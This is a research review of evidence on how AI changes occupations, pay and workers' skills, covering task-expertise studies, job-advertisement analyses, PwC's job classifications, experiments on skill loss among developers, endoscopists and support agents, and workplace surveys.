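Ranking occupations by expertise can give quite different results from ranking them by schooling. On average over 1980 and 2018, electricians scored 0.91 standard deviations above the average occupation in expertise, slightly higher than property managers at 0.81. A ranking by years of schooling would probably put electricians much lower. The expertise score is less reliable for managers, though.

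### Which tasks had gone by 2018

To find out how jobs had changed, Autor and Thompson compared the government's 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with the 2018 version of O*NET. The two sources almost never describe the same task in the same words, so comparing exact wording would have counted nearly every task as new. Autor and Thompson instead used embeddings, as Anthropic later did for its schooling scores, to measure how close each old description was in meaning to each new one. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977.

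They classed each task as expert or inexpert by comparing it with the occupation's average at the start of the period. They separately looked at whether an occupation had gained or lost tasks overall.

| Change in the occupation | Relative pay | Relative employment |
|---|---|---|
| Loses inexpert tasks or gains expert ones | Rises | Falls |
| Loses expert tasks or gains inexpert ones | Falls | Rises |
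| Gains tasks overall | Rises | Rises |
| Loses tasks overall | No fall | Falls |

The number of tasks and the expertise they required had separate effects, and changes in one were only weakly related to changes in the other. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in demand for the workers.

Autor and Thompson also ran a historical test that closely resembles Anthropic's task-removal exercise. They took the jobs of 1977, removed every routine, rule-bound task, and calculated how the average expertise of the remaining tasks would change. Over the next forty years, jobs with a predicted loss of expertise generally did become less expert, and their relative pay fell. Jobs with a predicted gain generally became more expert, and their pay rose while their relative employment fell. The relationship between expertise and pay was equally strong in both groups.

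In this test, pay also fell in occupations that stood to lose many routine tasks, regardless of how the expertise required for the remaining tasks changed. The simpler comparison in the table, by contrast, showed no fall in pay in occupations that lost tasks. Losing many tasks to computers may therefore have hurt workers even when those tasks were the easy ones.

This is the best available evidence that deleting tasks from a list can help predict later pay. But Autor and Thompson knew in hindsight that computers would take over rule-bound work, while workers may never hand over the tasks that Anthropic counts as covered. If AI takes over different tasks, the 1977 calculation's success won't apply to AI. The calculation also ranked tasks by expertise, and a ranking by schooling might not have predicted pay as well.

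Changes in how officials write job descriptions could also affect the results. If O*NET's writers used more technical language than their predecessors for only some occupations, those occupations would seem to require more expertise than before, even if the work had stayed the same. The test with routine tasks is less vulnerable to this problem because its prediction uses only the 1977 descriptions.

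### Job advertisements since ChatGPT

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern in the first years of generative AI. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises their analysis of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The number of advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI.

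Pay rose where AI could do the routine, less skilled parts of a job. For example, AI could do a human resources specialist's paperwork, leaving the specialist to handle difficult disputes between employees. Pay fell where AI could do the specialised parts of a job. The researchers give junior software engineers as an example.

Klein Teeselink described the comparison more precisely in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He and Carey compared jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, some with their expert tasks exposed and others with their inexpert tasks exposed. Pay in the jobs with inexpert tasks exposed rose relative to pay in the others. This tests the expertise model better than comparing exposed and unexposed jobs, because it holds the amount of exposure constant.

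But a relative rise of 2% could mean either that one group's pay rose or that the other's fell. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes the result more cautiously than the university does. It says Klein Teeselink and Carey found that advertised wages rose when automation raised the expertise a job requires but did not rise when automation lowered it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which also cites the study, calls the gain "slightly higher wages" over two and a half years. The evidence is therefore firmer for a small wage gain in jobs like property management than for a loss in jobs like travel agency.

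A change in the mix of vacancies can also raise average advertised pay without anyone earning more. Suppose employers advertise 50 junior jobs in human resources at $50,000 and 50 senior ones at $90,000, for an average of $70,000. If AI takes over the paperwork and the employers advertise only 25 of the junior jobs, the average rises to about $76,700, even though neither salary has changed and people trying to enter the occupation have fewer openings.

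The 6.1% fall may also have little to do with who can do the remaining work. Job advertisements fell more in countries with stricter employment protection. Klein Teeselink and Carey think firms there hesitate to hire people they may soon no longer need and could not easily dismiss. Countries with better digital infrastructure had smaller falls. If AI had simply been replacing workers, the falls might have been larger where firms could adopt it most easily.

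Klein Teeselink's separate study of Britain has the same ambiguity. He told Singh that hiring, pay and junior employment had fallen in the more exposed firms and occupations, mainly the well-paid ones. But he thinks this "could all just reflect uncertainty" among employers about whether they will need the staff in a few years. In that case, employers would be cutting back before AI had taken over any tasks.

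In Britain, the more and less exposed occupations moved together until ChatGPT appeared, which makes AI a more plausible cause of the later gap. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found an earlier decline elsewhere. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit many exposed office jobs at about the time ChatGPT was released. These shocks are less likely to explain the wage result, because they would have to affect two equally exposed groups of jobs differently.

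### Whether less expert workers move in

In the expertise model, when an occupation loses its expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how many more people could qualify for each occupation because of generative AI. They had language models rate the expertise required by 19,265 O*NET tasks in 923 occupations, then rate it again for a worker with a capable AI assistant. They also estimated which tasks AI could take over completely.

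Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimate therefore covers both the removal of hard tasks and what Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. Hosseini and Lichtinger give the example of nurse practitioners, who could use real-time guidance to carry out parts of a diagnosis that previously required a physician. They combine the two effects to get a new level of required expertise for each occupation, and they call the number of workers who meet the new level but not the old one the "potential supply shift".

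The number of people who would newly qualify for a job if AI made it somewhat easier is small for jobs that require little expertise, because most people could already do them. It grows as jobs become more demanding, then drops sharply for the most demanding ones. Few people would newly qualify as surgeons, for example, because few are close to qualifying now. Occupations with almost the same exposure to AI can therefore differ widely in how many newcomers they might attract.

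The estimated productivity gains, by contrast, keep growing almost to the top. Whether pay rises depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends on how much more work customers buy when it becomes cheaper. In a textbook version of the calculation, with σ as the elasticity of demand,

change in pay ≈ (1 − 1/σ) × productivity gain − (1/σ) × increase in workers

If σ is 2, a 20% gain in productivity raises pay by about 10%, and a 20% increase in the number of workers lowers it by the same amount. If σ is 4, the productivity gain raises pay by 15% and the extra workers lower it by only 5%. The same loss of expert tasks could therefore raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another, and Klein Teeselink told Singh that economists know little about which jobs have elastic demand.

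In Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulation, the most expert occupations do best, because they become more productive and few new workers enter them. Occupations in the upper middle of the wage range also become more productive, but lose part of the premium they earned from being hard to enter. Pay rises somewhat in low-wage jobs as people leave them for better ones. Overall, wages become more unequal across occupations.

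These results concern who could enter an occupation, not who has entered one, and an employer may still ask for a degree or licence that the work no longer requires. Hosseini and Lichtinger caution that a language model's rating of how much easier AI makes a task is hard to check, but they compared their ratings with the Anthropic Economic Index. Users delegated more of the tasks rated automatable, and more often sought to learn about the tasks rated easier with AI's help. This supports the distinction between taking over a task and assisting with it, but it doesn't show that anyone has used Claude to enter a new occupation.

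If newcomers do arrive, it may take years. In a second version of their model, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how long people in each occupation would need to retrain for every other. A nurse, for example, can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law demand similar expertise overall. In the model, when AI shortens retraining, that change by itself eventually reduces wage inequality between occupations by about 9%, and roughly 80% of the reduction happens within nine years. Most of the effect could therefore be missing from the three or four years of data since ChatGPT's release.

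Hosseini and Lichtinger cite de Souza (2026), who found that AI used in production in Brazil increased the employment of low-skilled and young workers. The model predicts this kind of change, but the low-skilled workers may not have entered occupations that were once closed to them.

Research on companies that adopt AI suggests the opposite. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified adopters by their advertisements for work involving generative AI, then compared those companies' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew rather than because junior employment shrank. Senior staff also moved towards the occupations most exposed to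 AI, while junior staff seem to have moved away from them.

Junior workers aren't necessarily less expert, since a new graduate may know more about some tasks than a manager. But if AI were opening expert occupations to newcomers on a large scale, adopters would probably hire more inexperienced people for work exposed to AI. These companies seem to have wanted more experienced people instead.

### Professionalised and democratised jobs

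The consultancy PwC divides jobs in much the same way as Anthropic. In PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), a job is "professionalised" if AI takes the less expert tasks, as with a recruiter who no longer screens CVs but still negotiates contracts. It is "democratised" if AI takes the more expert ones, as with an inventory clerk who no longer manages the inventory but still moves the stock. The classification comes from Klein Teeselink and Carey's data, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

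Of the advertised jobs PwC classified, more than twice as many were democratised as professionalised, and the remaining 26% had low exposure to AI. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that deskilling was more common than upskilling, even though PwC ranks tasks by expertise and Anthropic ranks them by schooling. PwC's growth figures come from the six countries with the longest-running data.

| | Professionalised jobs | Democratised jobs |
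|---|---|---|
| Share of advertised jobs | 22% | 52% |
| Growth in advertisements, 2018–2025 | 39% | 17% |
| Growth in average advertised pay, 2021–2025 | 37% | 26% |
| Growth in the number of skills demanded, 2018–2025 | 68% | 33% |

The pay data fit the expertise model, but the job advertisement data seem to contradict it. Under the model, professionalised jobs should become harder to enter, so their employment should fall relative to democratised jobs. Employers instead advertised more professionalised jobs.

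When pay and employment rise together, the most likely cause is higher demand, as Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies. Customers and employers may have wanted more of the work that professionalised occupations do, regardless of AI. But Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that adopters added senior staff, which suggests that AI may have contributed to this demand. Democratised jobs may also have lost a larger share of their tasks, which could outweigh the arrival of newcomers.

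Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of employment. If professionalised jobs become harder to fill, an employer may have to advertise the same vacancy several times, so advertisements could rise while the number of people in the occupation falls. An easier job might fill after one advertisement. The gap in PwC's figures could therefore partly result from the scarcity that the model predicts.

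The timing is another reason for caution, because PwC measures growth in advertisements from 2018 and more than half of the period had passed before ChatGPT was released. The chart compares totals for two very different groups of occupations, without adjusting for industry or the pandemic. Pay is more informative because PwC found that the gap widened from 2022, but average advertised salaries can also change when employers advertise a different mix of jobs.

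PwC recommends that workers consider moving towards professionalised jobs. That advice is easier to follow for someone who already has the expertise.

PwC also looked at entry-level jobs in the United States that are highly exposed to AI. Some of these jobs, which PwC calls "seniorised", have begun to require skills such as leadership or strategic decision-making. Advertisements for seniorised jobs grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while advertisements for the others fell by 10%. This could mean that employers still hire beginners who can do more demanding work from the start.

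Part of the difference may come from the definition of a seniorised job. A job counts as seniorised if its advertisements mention a suitable new skill at least ten times, and a skill counts as new only if mentions rose from five or fewer in 2019 to more than ten in 2025. An occupation whose advertisements are growing quickly in number is more likely to pass these thresholds, even if the typical advertisement hasn't changed. If an occupation goes from 1,000 advertisements to 3,000 and one in 250 mentions leadership throughout, mentions rise from four to twelve, and the job looks seniorised only because it has more advertisements.

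### Studies that measure only how much is exposed

Most labour-market research on AI measures how much of a job is exposed, not whether the exposed tasks are the hard ones. This is true of Anthropic's March 2026 labour-market paper by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, which Hosseini and Lichtinger list among several studies that found declines in the employment or hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations. The paper's measure of exposure uses data on what people do with Claude, which is an advantage over estimates of what AI could do. But travel agents and property managers could have the same score, so the measure can't be used to test whether deskilled and upskilled occupations are diverging.

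Junior hiring could decline whether AI takes over an occupation's routine tasks or its expert ones. If it takes over the routine tasks, employers lose the work they used to give beginners. Beginners should find the job easier to enter if AI takes over the expert tasks, but employers may need fewer people overall. Only a comparison of pay and hiring in the two groups of occupations could distinguish between these explanations.

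Findings on pay at firms more exposed to AI conflict. In *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) used records of 138 million US workers and found that average wages at firms with more exposed occupations fell by 4.5% relative to less exposed firms after ChatGPT's release. Starting wages fell by 6.3% for new junior positions and by 5.9% for mid-level positions. PwC, however, found that staff costs per employee had grown by 24% since 2018 at companies in the most exposed sectors and by 17% at those in the least exposed.

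Azar and colleagues offer stronger evidence of AI's effects than PwC does, because they compare firms by the occupations they employed before ChatGPT and look for a change after its release. PwC gives every company the exposure score of its sector, and acknowledges that its figures leave out firms that went out of business or had less than $50 million in annual turnover. Staff cost per employee also rises when a company hires fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise.

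Lower starting pay could reflect either easier entry or weaker demand. It is evidence of easier entry only if more people are entering, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink's results show little sign of that.

AI agents may have made demand even more important. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compared firms with different exposure to agents before and after a release on 29 September 2025. More exposed firms cut their job advertisements across a wide range of occupations. The comparison used broad groups, such as "sales and office occupations", that contain both deskilled and upskilled jobs. Still, the general decline suggests that in the short run, firms reacted more to how much work agents might do than to which tasks would be left for people.

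### Travel agents, technical writers and property managers

Official figures on pay and employment can't show by themselves whether Anthropic's three example occupations are changing as the model predicts. Demand for travel agents rises and falls with tourism, and online booking had changed their work long before Claude. Demand for technical writers depends heavily on hiring by software companies, and demand for property managers depends on construction and interest rates. A rise in travel agents' employment after the pandemic would match the prediction for a deskilled occupation, but it would have happened without AI too.

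The predictions are relative to other occupations, so checking only whether each occupation's pay rose or fell may lead to the wrong conclusion. Inflation alone could raise dollar pay in all three. Official employment projections don't solve the problem, because they are forecasts and already include assumptions about technology.

A fair test would compare each occupation with others that are equally exposed to AI but lose a different part of their work, as Klein Teeselink and Carey did. For example, technical writers could be compared with an occupation in the same industries that loses mostly simple tasks. If the writers' pay fell relative to that occupation's while their employment rose relative to it, a general slump in software hiring would be an unlikely explanation. If both fell relative to that occupation, lower demand would be the better explanation.

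Even that comparison could not separate raises from the changes Freund and Mann describe in who does a job. Records that follow the same people over time would show whether the property managers who stayed got raises and what happened to those who left.

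## Experiments and clinical studies on workers' own skills

To find out whether people gain or lose skill by working with AI, researchers have to test them without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested software developers who had just learned a new tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors found growths in the bowel before and after a period with AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed customer-service agents, including when their AI system was down.

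| Study | What the AI did | Random assignment | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Hard and routine parts: explained ideas, wrote and fixed code | Yes | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz |
| Budzyń and colleagues | A hard part: spotting growths | No | About 3 months | Share of examinations that found an adenoma |
| Pedersen and colleagues | A hard part: spotting growths | No | About 70 to 310 examinations per doctor | Share of examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more |
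| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Hard and routine parts: suggested replies and relevant documents | Only in a small pilot | Several months | Length of chats during outages |

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "never-skilling" for cases in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work they would have learned from. The developers' experiment is about never-skilling, while the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues is about experienced doctors who might lose skills they already have.

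### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

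In the experiment summarized in Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Some of these errors involved central ideas in Trio. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer starts an operation without telling the program to wait for it, and the quiz covered the idea behind that warning. The developers without AI seem to have learned some of the hardest material by fixing errors, which can feel like the tedious part of programming.

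The experiment took about an hour, including the quiz. The developers received a flat fee, had instructions to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. Someone who needed Trio for a job might go back and learn it properly. But Shen and Tamkin expect newer AI agents, which do much more of the work than a chat assistant, to reduce learning further.

A larger trial tested people on work outside their own field. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of AI's effects on skills, says the trial involved almost 1,000 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, who did better on data science tasks when they had AI. But Shen and Tamkin report that the non-technical consultants did not keep their new abilities once they lost access, and the researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". This matters for the theory that AI will let less expert people into skilled occupations, because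 those people may be able to do the work only while the AI is available and may not notice its mistakes.

### Doctors who had become used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI systems in both studies help with this skilled part of the examination by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still moves the instrument, decides whether a spot is a growth, and removes it if necessary.

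The 19 Polish doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their four centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did 648 examinations without AI and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of them, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues compared two different periods, so their comparison wasn't randomised, even though the centres randomly chose the days on which the AI was on. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes between the two periods could still have contributed to it.

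*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. The average for all adenomas is weak evidence against skill loss, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas is a better objection because it hardly changed. If the doctors did get worse, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

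The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues ran from 2021 to 2025 and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The percentages are the shares of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, their combined rate was still above its starting level, mainly because the doctors who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the final phase. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, almost no gain remained. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly.

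This result makes the Polish finding less worrying but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

The trial provides weaker evidence about beginners. They took well over a year to get from the first phase to the last, and no comparison group trained without AI during that time. The beginners might have improved more on their own. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

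### Customer-service agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. An AI system based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. The company introduced the system gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't.

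With AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed but a small decline in quality. New agents with AI resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that took agents without it eight to ten months to reach.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. Weaker agents got higher customer ratings when they had AI. The best fifth of agents got lower ratings with AI, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These top agents were handling several chats at once, and with AI they stayed away from each chat for longer. This looks more like an interrupted routine than a loss of skill, since the experiment measured their work while they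 had the AI.

The outages in the earlier study are better evidence about skill. When the AI system failed, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The improvement was small in outages after one month of use and larger after three, as one would expect if the agents were learning. It appeared among agents who had often followed the AI's suggestions from the start, but not among those who had usually ignored them.

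But there were few outages, and the estimated time saved during them was larger than the 10% to 15% saved when the AI was working. Agents probably don't work better without the AI than with it, so they may have had easier chats during outages, or the estimate may be imprecise. Shorter chats also aren't necessarily better, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these chats had solved the customer's problem.

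Even so, the agents plausibly learned more than the developers did. They saw suggestions for months, chose which ones to use, and found out how customers responded. Their managers had little time for coaching and often just told them to work faster, whereas the AI showed them what a good agent might write.

The AI was most useful for moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Most agents already knew how to solve common problems such as resetting a password, and the AI had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. It therefore helped beginners most with work somewhat beyond them, which they still did themselves. This is close to what Althoff and Reichardt call simplification.

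### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How developers used AI | Number of developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
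| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Developers who asked for finished code could still learn if they then tried to understand it. Retyping the code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

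These groups are very small, and the developers chose their own approach. A curious developer might ask more questions and also do better on a quiz without AI, so the table can't show that changing habits would raise anyone's score.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a similar difference between ways of using AI, but a better overall result. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the study had 211 students and that the gain from AI was 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the overall gain was smaller. It lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Contractor and Reyes call these uses augmentation and automation, much as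 Anthropic does. The students again chose how to use AI.

The different overall results may come from what the AI replaced. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which probably helped them on a test about the topic. Developers with AI spent less time fixing errors, and fixing errors was how the others had learned Trio. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, similarly distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill. A routine task may provide more of that practice than a hard one.

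Having more time doesn't guarantee that people learn more, though. The review describes another randomised study, of 117 university students, in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but did not gain significantly more knowledge than those who had other kinds of support or none.

Limiting the answers an AI gives can also help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that guide learners with questions or hold back answers can prevent such losses, but have not yet produced better results than learning without AI.

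Asking for hints may have a similar effect. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems. After losing access to the AI, those who had used it solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials with 1,222 participants in which the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

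A drop in performance right after people lose access to AI isn't always a loss of skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* points out that they may be less motivated or need time to adjust. Not every experiment finds a drop, either. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants kept some of their gains when they answered questions without AI. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so the researchers don't call this learning.

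AI can also be designed to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to interpret ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The study is too small to establish that AI teaches as well as an expert, but it suggests that AI could help beginners who have no good mentor.

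### Longer periods, pay and Anthropic's occupations

The longest-running evidence comes from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose, but their scores on exams taken without AI fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between students may explain part of the result. Workers may also respond differently, because they usually learn as a by-product of getting a job done.

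None of the workplace studies shows how AI affects workers' pay or careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but managers told them that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income, so faster agents may have earned more at first. The managers also warned that companies often raise their targets when too many agents meet them, so a beginner who learns faster with AI may not keep the extra money.

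The experiments also don't test Anthropic's division of occupations into deskilled and upskilled ones. They compare people with and without AI, or the same people before and after using it. None compares workers who lose hard tasks with workers who lose routine ones. A travel company could run such a test by having AI plan the trips at some of its branches and handle tickets and payments at others. After a year, agents from both groups would plan a complicated trip without AI.

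For property managers, the test would have to include assistants who are still learning the job. An assistant who reviews hundreds of rents may learn what makes a building profitable, which she would need to know to negotiate a loan later. Reviewing rents has a low schooling score, but the score doesn't measure how much a worker learns from doing a task.

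## Surveys and workplace reports on how jobs are being redesigned

Employers mostly decide whether an assistant property manager keeps reviewing rents once Claude can do it. Surveys give some idea of what workers and employers want or expect from AI, and company interviews describe what some companies have done. This evidence covers hiring and the division of work better than pay, and very little of it comes from travel agencies or property managers.

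### What Claude users say about their own jobs

Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's Claude sessions. In the survey, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, 68% said they were learning more, and 82% reported gains in the scope of their work. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, most commonly because they were doing things they had not done before. Many users are therefore taking on new tasks as well as handing existing ones to AI.

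People with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could do a share of their tasks entirely on its own that was about 10 percentage points lower than the share estimated by people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that experienced people know things about particular situations that AI can't easily imitate. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that takes judgement and awareness of context. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

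Senior and junior workers may have different duties even if O*NET lists them under the same occupation. For example, a senior property manager meets the board while a newcomer updates the records, so AI could take over most of the newcomer's work but little of the senior manager's.

Respondents worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would. Looking ahead ten years, just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and a similar share hoped to work with AI on something meaningful.

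These people are far from typical workers. They all use Claude, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions during the roughly three-week study period, so people who tried Claude and gave up are missing. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

Only 12% of respondents were women, and they handed over whole tasks less often than men in similar occupations. People who handed over more were also more likely to say their skills had gained value, so a balanced sample might have given a figure below 57%. The answers are also self-assessments, and the experiments on skill loss show that people can finish work with AI without learning much from it.

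*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could do four-fifths or more of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. In the Economic Index Survey, over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The questions differ, but Claude users seem to expect much more of AI than the average worker does.

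### What workers want AI to do

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to do particular tasks completely for them. The 844 tasks came from O*NET, and all could be done on a computer. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work, and nearly half of those answers mentioned that the task was repetitive.

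Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or thought their job depended on. Those in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. Some were happy for AI to manage their projects but did not want it to create anything.

Many workers therefore want the change that Anthropic calculated for property managers, who would lose their routine work and keep the more demanding work. Anthropic's exercise found this change in few occupations. However, some tedious tasks are ones that Anthropic scores as needing a lot of schooling. A university teacher may be glad to stop grading essays, for example, but Anthropic counts grading among the tasks whose removal would deskill the job.

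People's use of Claude did not match these wishes. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues think early adopters and certain types of job dominate the usage data. But the comparison isn't adjusted for how many people work in each occupation, so ten small occupations would have a small share even if everyone in them used Claude every day. The data also predate most of the clerical work that businesses now send through the API. The mismatch is a reason not to treat usage as a measure of what workers want, but it doesn't show that people give Claude the tasks they would rather do themselves.

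Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement the same tasks need. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more than the experts considered necessary. In 16 occupations, including travel agents, the experts' most common rating was that AI could do the task alone. Editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly said that human involvement was essential throughout.

An employer who asked only the experts would redesign these jobs very differently from one who asked only the staff. The experts may not know what clients expect from a travel agent, and travel agents may not know what the latest AI can do.

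### What employers plan and what they have done

Employers who learn that AI could do more of their staff's work don't necessarily plan to employ fewer people. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers, most of them self-employed and running small firms. They told randomly chosen respondents what share of the core tasks in tax occupations a computer could already do, according to a government research institute. The figure was 100% for tax clerks, who do bookkeeping and payroll, and 62% for tax advisers. Nearly all respondents had guessed lower.

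| Employers' expectation or plan | Average effect of learning the figures |
|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissals over three years | No significant change |
| Profit growth | +2.6 percentage points |
| Revenue growth | +1.6 points |
| Wage growth | +0.3 points |
| Share planning further training for staff | +5 points, from 76% |

German law fixes many of tax advisers' fees, so a firm that saves time earns more mainly by serving more clients. Clerks were scarce, with more than three vacancies for every unemployed clerk. Some employers said that tax advice is a "people's business" in which clients want personal explanations, and some clients still bring their receipts in a box. The employers expected to retain their clerks and keep most of the gain.

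The firms were reacting to a forecast rather than to AI itself. More than two-thirds of the smallest firms never used generative AI. The forecast led firms that used AI regularly to plan fewer dismissals and less hiring.

Anthropic interviewed 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that two-thirds of them were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that were hiring less expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who left.

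Anthropic interviewed its own customers and, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy.

Workers seldom benefited directly. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that, of the uses for which interviewees described a benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% helped employees directly, mostly by sparing them tedious work. Only 1% gave people more time off.

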